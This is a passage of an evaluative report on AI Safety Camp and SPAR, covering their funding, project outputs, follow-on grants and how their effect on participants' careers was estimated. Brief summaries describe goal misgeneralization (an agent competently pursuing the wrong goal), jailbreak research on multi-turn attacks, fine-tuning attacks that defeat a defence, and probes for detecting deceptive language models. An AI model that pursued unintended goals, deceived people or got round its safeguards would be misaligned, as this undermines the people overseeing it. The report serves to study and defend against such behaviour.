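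One mentee's testimonial shows how hard it is to judge how much SPAR helps people's careers. Greta, who worked on a way to detect undesired behaviour in AI systems, was offered an AI safety role at Google during the program and wrote that SPAR had "no doubt" helped. It may well have, but Google made the offer before she had finished, so she must have been a strong candidate on other grounds too.

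Kairos also now says that the best people in its programs need five to nine months to have an impact, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. For SPAR, this refers to roughly the top tenth of participants. Kairos itself had picked them out as promising, and it may have been more likely to notice people who were already moving quickly. The estimate is therefore little guide to the other nine-tenths, who will include many students with a year or more of their degree left.

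### Fifty million dollars

SPAR once had a modest budget. Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* records a grant of $189,350 to match aspiring researchers with mentors. Good Ventures, the foundation that provided most of Open Philanthropy's money, lists a grant with the same description at $13,300. Neither entry includes a reason for the difference. They may be separate grants, or one grant that the funder later reduced, perhaps because SPAR moved to Kairos.

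In 2026, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, gave Kairos $50 million for two years. That is $25 million a year, about 200 times what AI Safety Camp wanted for AISC12's basic costs. The money pays for all of Kairos's work, including workshops, university groups and a planned incubator for new organisations. Kairos has not published how much will go to SPAR, so it isn't possible to work out SPAR's cost per mentee.

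Kairos advertised for a head of SPAR at $170,000 to $230,000 a year. The bottom of that range is $44,000 more than AI Safety Camp's entire basic budget for AISC12.

Until recently, though, SPAR was also run cheaply. In January 2026, shortly before more than 400 mentees started work, Kairos had only three staff, who also ran other programs. It had deliberately chosen programs that cost little per extra participant. In late 2025, Kairos was looking for a part-time contractor at $25 to $45 an hour to help organise workshops, Demo Day and individual conversations with mentees. It admitted in the advertisement for a head of SPAR that the program had grown to need more attention than its staff could give it.

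The camp and SPAR both had too few organisers for their many teams, and SPAR has now found the money to fix this. By the time of its announcement, Kairos had 12 staff and was aiming for 18 by the end of 2026. It has hired a new lead for SPAR and plans to spend more on things such as computing. According to the advertisement, it may also pay stipends to mentors, mentees or both, and run a third round each year.

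One reader of the announcement warned against growing too quickly and feared that Kairos was starting too many things at once, in areas where it would be hard to tell whether it was succeeding. Another asked how Kairos would make sure that the people it trains don't help AI companies move faster. This reader worried that companies may need a certain amount of safety work before they can release more powerful systems, in which case training more safety researchers could speed up those releases.

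Someone who runs a university group and knows Kairos well replied that it screens for people who care about the outcome and encourages them to think about whether to work at the companies at all. They added that because far fewer people work on safety, it would probably be worth training one safety researcher even if that meant accidentally training one for the other side. The critic wasn't satisfied, with some reason. If safety work is the bottleneck, its scarcity also makes each additional researcher more useful to the companies. The critic wanted a serious program that encourages people to leave when they think they are making things worse.

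Remmelt Ellen has the same worry about technical projects at AI Safety Camp, and responds by backing work there to stop AI directly. Some of SPAR's mentors work at AI companies, so Kairos would find it much harder to take that position, even if its staff agreed with him.

Kairos's announcement of the incubator for early 2027 gives no dates for a SPAR round that year. A spring round seems likely, because SPAR has usually run twice a year and told applicants in early 2026 that the next round would probably not come until autumn. If the spring round follows last year's calendar, mentors can propose projects until the end of November, and mentees can apply from mid-December. Someone the camp rejects in December could then apply to SPAR straight away.

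### Other remote programs

SPAR is the largest program of its kind, but several other organisations offer newcomers remote or mostly remote research. They include the Future Impact Group; Arcadia Impact, which has a taskforce on AI governance; MARS, in Cambridge; and Apart Research, which uses weekly progress forms.

Unlike all of these, Algoverse charges participants a fee. This means its organisers don't have to persuade donors every year, which has been a constant difficulty for the camp. But the fee also keeps out people who would find a remote program most useful, such as a student in a low-income country who can't afford to travel to an in-person program. It also gives the organisers a reason to accept applicants who are unlikely to benefit, because they earn money from each participant, whereas a SPAR mentor who takes on one more person only gets more work.

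## What the projects have produced

Most AI Safety Camp projects produce something public, but few produce a research paper. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* lists 27 AISC10 projects, usually with links to what each team made. The table below counts each project once, by the most finished output listed. Papers rank highest, whether or not a journal or conference had accepted them. Other public writing comes next, then tools and code, then campaigns, then talks, slides and posters.

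| Most finished result | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 4 | A survey of representation engineering |
| Post, report or written proposal | 10 | Essays comparing simulators and agents |
| Tool, code or prototype | 4 | A template for Sakana's AI Scientist |
| Campaign | 1 | Flyers and short videos about AI companies |
| Talk, slides or poster only | 5 | Experiments with quantilizers |
| Unclear | 3 | Links without a description |

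Just over half the projects ended in a paper or other writing. Four of the 27 projects (15%) produced a paper, whereas SPAR says that most of its projects lead to a paper or preprint. Talks rank last because 25 of the 27 teams gave a short one at the same online conference.

All 27 projects on the list produced something, but AI Safety Camp had advertised 32 for that edition. The other five may have collapsed, or their teams may never have sent in a summary. If all five ended with nothing public, that would be about 16% of the projects advertised.

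Having more people on a team didn't help much. The four papers came from teams of four to seven people, while the largest team, which listed 23 members, published an intermediate report and two tools for exploring a model.

Some teams that gave only a talk had interesting results. Benjamin Kolb's team ran successful tests of quantilizers, and another team found that leading language models can discover the laws of an invented toy world, though not reliably. Outsiders can't check either result without a paper or code. Sakana added a different team's template to the official code for its AI Scientist, so at least one outside group thought that work was worth keeping.

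A listed result can also be smaller than the plan. AI Safety Camp said the project on pausing large training runs would lead to a comprehensive white paper for people attending AI safety summits, but the project's entry links to a web page.

The count is also a snapshot, from a list that LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page dates to 5 September 2025, less than five months after the projects ended. One AISC10 team studied jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse. Its entry links to code and reports that attacks spread over several messages work better than single-message attacks "across the board". But the team's August 2025 paper, *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem*, found that multi-message attacks do about as well as single-message attacks that the attacker can retry. The list therefore misses at least one paper, and the entry's summary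 includes a finding that the team had already qualified.

A similar count for AISC11 isn't possible yet. AI Safety Camp published summaries of the projects' plans, but no list of results appears to be public.

### Goal misgeneralization

The camp's best-known technical result came from AISC5 in 2021. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and their teammates wanted to know whether an AI system could stay competent in a new situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Researchers had predicted this kind of failure but had few clear demonstrations of it.

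The team trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the team moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned to go right because doing so had always earned the reward during training.

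An agent trained to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze made a similar mistake, heading for the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

The work appeared at ICML in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind adopted the term in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and gave examples from other systems, including an agent that learned to follow a partner and kept following when the partner led it the wrong way. Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined one of the team's maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found eleven channels in its network that tracked the cheese, and could partly steer the agent by changing them.

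The agent did pick up a spurious correlation, which is an old problem in machine learning, but the experiments separated a loss of skill from a change of goal, and a change of goal is more dangerous in a powerful system. The experiments don't show how often large language models will fail this way. Still, this is an excellent result for a part-time project by a handful of people, and probably no other result from the camp has been used by so many researchers.

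### Representation noising

An AISC9 team led by Domenic Rosati worked on a problem with models whose weights anyone can download. A developer can train such a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo this with a little further training, called fine-tuning, on harmful examples.

The team first set out four conditions for a good defence. It should resist the attack, preserve the model's ordinary abilities, work against harmful examples the defender hadn't seen, and still let honest users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. The last condition matters because a released model is much less useful if nobody can adapt it.

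Its proposed defence, Representation Noising, is meant to remove the information an attacker would need. Most safety training changes a model's outputs but leaves much of its information about harmful tasks intact. The team instead trained the model so that its internal activity on harmful text resembled random noise in every layer, while its activity on harmless text stayed much the same. In the team's tests, the defended model resisted fine-tuning attacks that succeeded against an ordinary one, and it could still learn harmless tasks. The team acknowledged that the defence failed against some stronger attacks and worked only for harms similar to those used in its training.

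The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2024. Ellen lists it under its original title, which said the method "effectively prevents" harmful fine-tuning. The published title uses "a defence mechanism" instead, and later work suggests the more modest wording was wise. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this defence and a rival one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat protection that had looked solid in the original tests.

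So the method doesn't make it safe to release a dangerous model's weights. But it was an early attempt at a hard problem, good enough that a strong group took the trouble to break it, and researchers learned something about how to test such defences. The paper is good evidence that camp teams can do serious research, but weaker evidence that they can do it without senior help, because its authors included experienced academics such as Frank Rudzicz and Hassan Sajjad.

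### AI Standards Lab

Koen Holtman's AISC8 team, which drafted text for the European standards committee he sat on, continued its work as AI Standards Lab. Under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a company following the official standards meets the corresponding legal requirements, so a vague standard could let a company formally meet its obligations while doing little about safety.

Few people on standards committees have time to write precise text about AI risks, and volunteers can help. In 2024, the lab's members released a long catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI and ways to manage them. They gave up their copyright so that committees and regulators could copy the text. The catalogue may be more useful than a new algorithm to someone writing a standard by a deadline.

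Ariel Gil, who works at the lab, told donors in January 2025 that the European standards then in preparation would have been "a lot weaker" without the project. He argued that camp volunteers can start work that funders wouldn't yet support, and that early results then make that work easier to fund. The lab's later grants are consistent with this account.

His claim about the standards is much harder to check. Many people negotiate a standard over several years, so an outsider can't easily tell which clauses one group improved, or whether someone else would have made the same changes. Holtman was already on the committee and might have found helpers elsewhere. When a donor mentioned that the lab came out of the camp, even Ellen replied on AI Safety Camp's fundraising page that he "wasn't sure about the counterfactual". Gil's testimony is reasonable evidence that the camp got the lab started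 sooner, but weak evidence of how much the lab changed the standards.

### Testing whether language models update consistently

An AISC10 team led by Sohaib Imran asked whether language models change their beliefs as probability theory requires. Suppose a model assigns even odds to a speaker being a doctor or a farmer, and then reads the sentence "I was on call all night." If it rates a doctor as eight times as likely as a farmer to say this, it should now assign odds of eight to one that the speaker is a doctor, or a probability of about 89%.

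Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *E*:

log [P(*A* | *E*) / P(*B* | *E*)] − log [P(*A*) / P(*B*)] = log [P(*E* | *A*) / P(*E* | *B*)]

The left side is how far the model's belief moves after it is given the evidence. The right side is how far it should move, based on the probability the model assigns to the evidence under each hypothesis. A language model assigns probabilities to text, so a researcher can estimate both sides from the model and compare them.

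The team built a dataset to test how closely language models' updates follow Bayes' rule, and defined a score for this, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. It then scored models from five families and compared the scores with each model's size, amount of training text, and results on common benchmarks. Larger and more capable models updated more consistently with the rule.

The team tested only models that had not had the further training that turns them into chatbots, so the result may not hold for the systems people use. Size, training data and benchmark scores tend to rise together, so it is hard to say what causes the improvement. A model can also update consistently from an absurd starting belief.

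The team says in its summary that the results have important implications for governing language models, but doesn't explain what a regulator should do differently. The research is a good fit for the camp, though, because five people at ten hours a week have about 700 hours, which is enough for one clear question, one measure and one dataset. The team published its code along with the paper.

### Follow-on grants

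By early 2025, according to Ellen, projects begun at the camp had received a total of $1.4 million in grants. His individual figures add up to $1.378 million for 11 projects:

| Project | Edition | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposals for high-risk AI, later AI Standards Lab | AISC8 | $594,000 | 43% |
| Limits of controlling AGI | AISC7 | $305,000 | 22% |
| Modelling cooperation | AISC3 | $240,000 | 17% |
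| Modularity in neural networks | AISC6 | $125,000 | 9% |
| Seven other projects | AISC1, 4, 5, 6 and 9 | $114,000 | 8% |

Two projects received almost two-thirds of the money, and four received 92%. The median for the 11 projects is $30,000. The first nine editions had about 103 teams, so roughly nine in ten have no grant on the list. Many probably never applied, since a team that has finished its paper or lost interest doesn't need money.

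The total may be slightly too high, because the cooperation project has two entries of $83,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. They could be separate grants from different years, but if one is a duplicate, the total falls to $1.295 million. But the total also leaves out the fund's 2025 recommendation of $328,000 for AI Standards Lab and Holtman's research company, which came after the list ends.

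The grant total mostly reflects what one funder thought was promising, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $715,000 of it, or 52%. This limits its use as a measure of quality, even though funders risk their own money. An organiser also leads the project on the limits of control, which has the second-largest share of the grants.

Funders also give grants for future work, not necessarily as a reward for past results. Neither goal misgeneralization nor Representation Noising appears on the list. Lucius Bushnaq's modularity project is a better example of a grant extending a camp project. He told donors that the research continued for two years, first with money from the Long-Term Future Fund and then at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

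Ellen also credits alumni with founding ten organisations. He traces only three to conversations at the camp: AI Standards Lab, Arb Research and AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field. The smaller number is the better guide to what the camp produced, because alumni may found organisations for unrelated reasons.

### The argument over papers

In early 2024, after AI Safety Camp warned that AISC9 might be its last edition, a critic said the list of papers the organisers had presented to donors was short. Only two dated from 2022 or later, one in what the critic considered a second-tier journal and the other at a workshop. The critic called this a poor rate for a program with dozens of participants a year, since participants in both AISC7 and AISC8 had had time to publish.

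Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers in total, so the rate had hardly dropped since 2018. If the camp had been good in its early years, as the critic accepted, papers were a bad way to tell whether it still was. This is a fair answer to the claim that the camp had declined, but Bushnaq also conceded that it had never produced many papers.

Linsefors said that most of the camp's value comes from what participants learn, and that many alumni have publications that aren't on the list. She cited Marius Hobbhahn, an AISC6 participant who went on to publish widely. Ellen wrote that the organisers had never tried to maximise papers, but "some came out anyway". He thought people should also count posts on LessWrong and similar forums, and said he would worry if later editions produced fewer papers, grants and jobs for their size.

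The organisers are right that a training program shouldn't be judged only by its participants' first papers. A student's first experiment is rarely worth publishing, and a lead who needs a paper by April will choose a safe question. But this reply makes the camp hard to criticise, because if weak projects count as training and strong ones count as research, no list of outputs could count against it. The critic suggested the better test of adding up the research that recent alumni go on to do. Linsefors thought this was reasonable but a lot more work.

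The list was also a poor record of what teams had published. It left out a paper on transformers that solve mazes, which an AISC8 team had posted in December 2023, shortly before the critic wrote. Papers can also take years to come out. For example, Linsefors and three others started one on decision-making at the first camp in 2018, and it appeared at NeurIPS in 2021.

The record has since improved. Representation Noising, a paper from the camp, appeared at a top conference, and AISC10 alone produced at least four papers, half as many as were on the list that started the argument. But that edition was much larger than the early ones, and its list includes no journal or conference acceptances for the four papers.

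### Why the quality is hard to judge

No independent reviewer seems to have read a representative sample of the camp's research. Arb Research studied the camp for the organisers, but mostly by asking alumni about their experiences and careers. Two of the camp's alumni founded Arb, though it assigned the main work to someone with no connection to the camp.

The remaining evidence consists of lists that the organisers compile from teams' own descriptions. Teams naturally describe their work favourably, and successful ones have more reason to reply. AI Safety Camp described most AISC8 teams as still working, but teams that intend to continue may never finish. The lists can also make one project look like several. The goal misgeneralization work, for example, led to a paper, two posts and a popular video.

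It is also hard to know what the camp added. Some authors would have done the work anyway:

- Justin Shovelain estimated that only about a quarter of the work on a post credited to AISC1 took place as part of the camp.
- Adam Shimi was already studying what it means for a system to have goals before he joined AISC4, and Ellen thought he would probably have written about as much without it.
- One of AISC10's four papers sets out Abram Demski's own research agenda, and he would presumably have written some version of it without his students.

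Some projects produced results that another group would have produced anyway. Shivam Raval's AISC10 team found that simple probes were competitive with a language model at detecting deception, and Apollo Research reached a similar conclusion in a paper at about the same time. The field would have known nearly as much without the team's work, though it is still useful as a check on Apollo's.

Other projects depended more on the camp. A participant called Sam met his collaborators at AISC3 and later worked with them on a survey of researchers about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He told donors that he probably wouldn't have done it otherwise and that several people had found the results useful.

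### What a fair blind review would involve

A fair review would start with every project in one edition, including those that collapsed, so that the organisers couldn't choose the examples. AISC9 would be a sensible choice because its slower papers have had time to appear. The reviewers would also need to compare these projects with work that people of similar experience did elsewhere or on their own, using a record of the hours each team spent.

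Someone outside the camp would remove names and program labels and put each project into the same short format, with links to data and code. Three specialists with no ties to the camp would then score each project for correctness, originality and usefulness. They should also say whether they recognised the work, since anyone in the field would immediately identify the goal misgeneralization project. Because one excellent result may be worth more than 20 forgettable ones, the review should publish each project's scores as well as the average.

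This wouldn't suit every project. Reviewers can check a paper's experiments without knowing who ran them, but the organizers of a flyering campaign have to show whom they reached and whether those people did anything afterwards. For advocacy projects, it would be fairer to compare the results with goals the team set in advance.

Reviewing an edition the size of AISC10 would take 162 hours if three reviewers each spent two hours on each of 27 projects, or 324 hours if they also reviewed an equal number of comparison projects. At $100 an hour, the 324 hours would cost $32,400. AI Safety Camp spent about $189,000 on AISC10, or $7,000 for each project on the output list, so the review would cost about a sixth as much as the edition. The organisers could hardly afford this every year, but a funder considering a large grant could pay for it once.

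Blind scores still wouldn't show which projects would have happened without the camp. The organisers could get some evidence on this with little effort by asking every prospective lead, before deciding on the application, what they would do if they were rejected. They could then check a year later what the rejected leads had done.

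## Whether participants' careers change

In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors ranks what participants learn and whom they meet above what their teams produce. If she is right, a donor should mainly ask how many participants go on to work on AI safety because of the camp.

In January 2024, Arb Research, a consultancy hired by the organisers, tried to determine whether the camp changed participants' careers. Its main evaluator, Sam Holton, had expected nearly all of them to be heading into AI safety already, and was surprised by how many seemed to owe their position to the camp.

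### What Arb counted

Arb surveyed alumni of all editions so far and got replies from 24 of about 249 people, just under 10%. It promised not to share anecdotes without permission, to encourage honest answers.

People with strong feelings about a program are more likely to answer a survey about it, so Arb also looked up the careers of 101 participants in AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. These editions were all online and had ended early enough for people to have published something since. The camp's statistics list only 91 participants for them, and most of the difference probably comes from AISC4, for which Arb lists 32 participants and the camp lists 24.

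Arb focused on new researchers because of a simple model of a research field:

productivity of the field = number of researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation

Allocation means how well the field assigns people to projects, with a maximum of 1. Arb argued that the number of researchers matters most because it is the only factor that can grow without limit. This makes sense for economic growth over a century, but it is a poor guide for a donor this year. The factors multiply, so making researchers 10% more productive is worth as much as having 10% more of them. Arb also gave a better reason. A short camp probably can't permanently change how hard or how well people work, and such changes would be very difficult to measure.

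### From 101 participants to eight

Arb first looked for people who had published nothing on AI before the camp but published at least one thing on it afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. It found 21, or 20.8%. Crediting the camp with all 21 assumes that none of them would have published without it.

Arb then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight, or 7.9%. This assumes that 13 of the 21 would have published anyway and the other eight would not. The rule is sensible but crude, because it excludes a machine learning student who would never have considered safety without the camp and keeps a beginner who had already decided to enter the field.

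In the survey, four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. For a very cautious estimate, Arb assumed that the camp had converted none of the people who didn't reply.

| Evidence | People | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Called the camp pivotal, among those who replied | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
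| First AI publication after the camp, no earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| Called the camp pivotal, among all alumni | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure. It estimated with 70% confidence that the conversion rate would be 5 to 10% if the camp continued in the same form.

### The price of a new researcher

To get the cost of each new researcher, Arb divided the camp's yearly budget, *B*, by the expected number of conversions, which is the rate *r* times the number of participants *N*:

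cost per new researcher = *B* / (*r* × *N*)

It assumed 100 participants a year and used the two ends of the organisers' proposed budget range, $60,000 and $300,000. At rates of 10% and 5%, the lower budget gives $6,000 and $12,000, and the higher budget gives $30,000 and $60,000.

Arb's summary gives only the middle two, as a range of $12,000 to $30,000, and Remmelt and Linsefors repeated that range in their appeal for donations. But the $12,000 figure combines the small budget with the low rate, and the $30,000 figure combines the large budget with the high rate. Those pairings would make sense if extra money raised the conversion rate, but Arb offers no evidence that it does. The full range of $6,000 to $60,000 is a fairer summary.

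Even that range leaves out the uncertainty from having only eight cases. The 95% interval for eight out of 101 is about 4 to 15%. The table lists those two rates and the cautious one alongside Arb's own.

| Conversion rate | Cost at $60,000 a year | Cost at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, top of the interval | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 10%, Arb's higher rate | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5%, Arb's lower rate | $12,000 | $60,000 |
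| 4%, bottom of the interval | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| 1.6%, the cautious estimate | $37,500 | $187,500 |

The cautious estimate is probably too low, since some of the 225 people who didn't reply must have had stories like those of the four who did. But it could still be too high, because those four could be wrong about what they would have done without the camp.

The formula gives a similar answer for an actual edition, AISC10, which cost about $189,000 and had 156 team members. Arb's rates imply a cost of about $12,000 to $24,000 per new researcher, and the cautious rate implies about $76,000.

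Arb compared its results with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. It calculated that the fund paid an average of $53,000 a year to people building up their skills, and about $80,000 a year to support a researcher. Arb favored these grants by assuming that every skill-building grant produced a new researcher. But the camp usually reaches people earlier, and many participants who change careers will need a skill-building grant later, so the $53,000 is partly an additional cost of turning a participant into a researcher.

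The formula also leaves out participants' time. If 100 people each work the 140 hours that AISC11 asked for, and five to ten of them become researchers, each new researcher takes 1,400 to 2,800 hours of volunteers' work. The other volunteers also get something from their hours, but for someone deciding whether to join, this figure matters more than the cost to donors.

### Would they have published anyway?

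The largest problem with the 7.9% is that Arb had no comparison group, which better statistics can't fix. People apply to the camp because they are already interested in AI safety, so they are more likely than others to publish on it whether or not they get in. Interest in AI also grew a lot between AISC4 in 2020 and Arb's report, so many people who never attended a camp published their first AI paper in those years.

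Arb could observe how many participants published for the first time after the camp, but had to guess how many would have done so without it. If 21% published after the camp and 13% would have published anyway, the camp's effect is eight percentage points, which is about what Arb estimated. If 19% would have published anyway, the effect is two points, and each new researcher costs $150,000 at the larger budget.

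A first publication is also an imperfect sign of a career in AI safety. Someone can write one paper and leave the field, and Arb's count included AI papers unrelated to safety. The count would leave out an engineer, campaigner or civil servant who works on AI safety full-time but publishes nothing. Arb counted publications only about a year and a half after AISC6 ended, so some of its participants probably published too late to be included.

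The tracked editions were also very different from the camp today. One was the ten-day AISC4, and about half of the people Arb tracked came from AISC6, the edition with established mentors. Its organisers accepted 21% of applicants, compared with 46% at AISC10. Mentoring may have made conversion more likely at AISC6, but stricter selection may also have admitted more people who would have succeeded anyway. Either way, Arb's rate is weak evidence about teams led by other early-career people.

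Arb assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp, which was reasonable for the mentors at AISC6. But today's leads are often still trying to enter the field, and they get more responsibility than anyone else on the team. The camp may help their careers more than those of other team members, but nobody seems to have measured this.

### Who carried out the assessment

The organisers paid for the assessment, and two of Arb's directors, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, were alumni with friends in the camp's community. Ellen wrote that he and Linsefors had asked Arb to do neutral research without their interference, and that Leech had deliberately left the work to Holton, an outsider. But Yagudin co-wrote the report, and Arb disclosed that it had invited both directors and both organisers to comment before publication. Ellen himself thought readers should take the report "with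 a grain of salt".

Holton's work looks honest, since he published the low estimate alongside the high ones and listed the reasons to doubt them. The survey is weaker because Arb names Leech, its own co-founder, among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. He may well be right about his own career, but there are so few such respondents that each one noticeably changes the estimates. Arb gives their number as four in one place and five in another. If Leech is one of the four, leaving him out lowers the cautious rate to 1.2% and raises the cost per researcher to between $50,000 and $250,000.

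### How good are the new researchers?

Arb did not try to judge the quality of anyone's research, but it did name some examples. Among those who called the camp pivotal, it considered Leech, then a doctoral student in AI at Bristol, typical and Lucius Bushnaq, then at Apollo Research, the most impactful. Among the eight it found by tracking careers, it chose Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as representative and Alex Mallen, then at EleutherAI, as the most impactful.

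These people are impressive, but they may not be typical. Choosing a representative from eight people involves a lot of judgement, and someone at a well-known organisation is easier to notice. If a typical convert does do research at Redwood, even $60,000 would be very good value.

In a comment on Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal, Thomas Kwa, who had questioned the camp's list of papers, also objected to counting researchers at all. He pointed out that a few people produce most of the value, so a program that converts one outstanding researcher could be worth more than one that converts ten average ones. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She said that having no very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp, but that she was less certain how well the successful ones would have done without it.

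She had therefore asked Arb to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, and said the results would appear in a second report. That report doesn't seem to be public. When Ellen raised money for AISC11 a year later, he presented testimonials and lists of jobs, grants and papers.

The value of a new researcher also depends on when they start. If each researcher costs $30,000 and works for ten years, a million dollars buys 333 years of research. In a reply to a comment on its report, Arb reduced this to about 75 years by counting each year as worth 20% less than the one before and assuming that only half the recruits become research scientists. Arb added that a three-year delay in starting would halve the value again. The 20% discount matters to anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years.

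### Forty-three jobs

Besides the ten organisations he credits to alumni, Ellen told donors that the camp had led to 43 jobs in AI safety. His list of positions doesn't quite add up to 43:

| Kind of position | Number |
|---|---|
| Jobs | 29 |
| Founders | At least 16 |
| Interns | 7 |
| Scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute | 4 |
| Contract work | 1 |

The jobs and founders add up to at least 45, so he may have added positions to the list without updating the total. Arb's report, from a year earlier, has a nearly identical list with 22 jobs and at least 13 founders. Seven more jobs in a year is good for a program this cheap, although some of the alumni may have started earlier and the organisers only found out that year.

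The first nine editions had about 364 team members, so 43 jobs would be roughly 12 for every 100 members. The true number is probably higher, because Ellen counted only the positions he knew about and noted that many other alumni were doing doctorates or independent research. But he counted positions rather than people, and one person can hold several in a row.

The list also doesn't show whether the camp made a difference to participants' careers. Arb gives the example of Rai Pokorny, a software engineer at Google who attended the camp and later joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Arb thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in his career than in the careers of the researchers Arb singled out.

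Even when the camp gets someone a job, the field may gain less than a whole researcher. Most employers would have hired another applicant instead, so the field gains only the difference between the two people, plus whatever the other applicant goes on to do. The gain is larger when an alumnus founds an organisation or brings in money that wouldn't otherwise have gone to safety. Arb made a related point about salaries. If a government or company pays a new researcher, the donor who funded the camp gets the research for free, but a charity that also has to pay the salary must take that money from something else.

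### What alumni say about their careers

Bushnaq has given the strongest testimony. In a comment on Ellen's appeal for AISC11, he wrote that without AISC6 it would probably have taken him at least a year longer to find a job in AI safety, and that he might never have found one. A year earlier, he had said that MATS could not have replaced the camp for him, and that he thought four of the six people on his team at Apollo had attended an edition of the camp.

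Other alumni describe getting into the field sooner. JJ Hepburn attended AISC3, helped organise AISC4, and then joined Linsefors at AI Safety Support. He estimated that the camp had brought forward his full-time work in AI safety by at least 18 months. Ariel Gil guessed at least a year. The camp gave Marcel Mir his first chance to work on AI governance. His AISC9 team's proposal on disclosing training data became a submission to the EU's AI Office, and by early 2025 he was about to start at the Center for Democracy and Technology in Brussels.

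Arb's method treats each person as either converted or not, so it doesn't count the extra research from someone who enters the field early. Suppose that out of 100 participants, the camp converts five who each work for ten years, and brings in another 20 a year sooner than they would have come. The five contribute 50 years of research and the 20 contribute 20 more, so counting only converts would miss more than a quarter of the total.

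However, people are bad at knowing what they would have done otherwise, and someone who loved a program will tend to give it credit. Several programs can also claim the same person. One participant left a job, spent four months on a camp project while taking a reading course, attended MATS twice, and then became an independent researcher. The camp and MATS could both count this as a success, and a donor who added up their successes would count one career twice. Marius Hobbhahn, who also attended both, wrote that the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but that MATS had mattered more.

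Linsefors describes an AISC6 participant who didn't think they were smart enough for safety research but wanted to try it before giving up. They now do it full-time. The camp probably makes the most difference for people like this, because a selective program would likely reject someone so unsure of themselves, or never receive their application.

The survey suggests that the usual benefit is more modest. Of 20 respondents, 14 had listed their camp project on later applications, and two of these thought it had been crucial to getting grants or jobs. About 30% gave the camp the highest score for helping their career. The median respondent had been in contact with five people from the camp since it ended. So a typical participant can expect a line on their CV and a few useful contacts rather than a new career, which is a reasonable benefit for 140 hours.

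The organisers also refer donors to a survey they did not commission, in which people rated the usefulness of 24 resources for learning about AI alignment. The camp had the highest average rating, 3.4 out of 4, and scored 3.7 among people paid to do technical alignment research. This is encouraging, but participants who did not continue in alignment after the camp had probably stopped answering surveys about it.

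### People who decide against it

One former participant wrote under Remmelt and Linsefors' appeal that the camp had helped them find out that policy research wasn't right for them. Their research partner went on to become a professional researcher. Arb's formula would count these two as at most one success, although the first person may have avoided spending years on the wrong career.

Others had more mixed experiences. An alumnus from 2021 found the camp "somewhat useful" for starting in AI safety, but in hindsight considered their own understanding at the time "pretty dumb". At least one AISC8 participant regretted joining. Very few respondents to Arb's survey reported bad experiences, and these were mainly frustrations with how their project had gone or how the team was organised. One respondent had since left AI safety, and another was still hoping to get in. We have no answers from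 nine-tenths of alumni, so we can't tell how common such outcomes are. A future survey should try hardest to reach people who spent two years looking for a job in the field and then gave up.

### No newer evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a similar assessment in 2025 or 2026. AI Safety Camp said that it had kept enabling participants to get jobs, but it said this in an appeal to donors for AISC12. The participants in AISC8 and AISC9 finished in 2023 and 2024, so they have now had at least as long to publish as the AISC6 participants had when Arb looked them up. Anyone could repeat Arb's search for the 187 team members of these two editions to see whether the rate had fallen under applicant-led projects, although there would still be no comparison group.

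### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

Rejected applicants could serve as a comparison group. At AISC10, project leads turned down 228 people. Comparing them directly with the people accepted would be unfair, because leads pick the applicants they think are strongest. But if each lead ranked the applicants, an evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked people accepted with the highest-ranked people rejected, who should be nearly equal in ability.

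A lottery would be better still. Each lead would name two applicants they would be equally happy to have, and toss a coin for the final place. No lead would have to take someone they didn't want. On average, the winners and losers would differ only in whether they got the place.

The main obstacle is the number of people required. Suppose 10% of those who lose the coin toss end up working in AI safety, compared with 18% of those who win. A study would need about 295 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With one coin toss in each of 30 projects, the camp would need about ten editions to reach that number. SPAR, which had 137 projects in spring 2026, could almost reach it in a single round with two tosses per project, but this would measure SPAR's effect, not the camp's.

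Some losers would join another project or program. The evaluator should still count them as losers, and count winners who drop out as winners, because removing either would make the groups unequal again. The study would then compare being offered a place with whatever people do without an offer, which is what a donor needs to know.

After two or three years, someone who doesn't know who won would look up what each person is doing. This would take about 295 hours for 590 people, at half an hour each. Using public records wherever possible would avoid the low response rate of Arb's survey, and counting anyone who spends at least half their working time on AI safety would include people who don't publish.

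Even a well-run lottery would mostly measure the camp's effect on borderline applicants, who may gain more or less from it than a project lead's first choice. Outstanding researchers are also so rare that the lottery would be too small to show whether the camp produces more of them. The interviews Linsefors asked Arb to do are still the best idea for studying that, especially if the interviewer also talks to people who knew the alumni before they joined.

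## How remote teams compare with in-person cohorts

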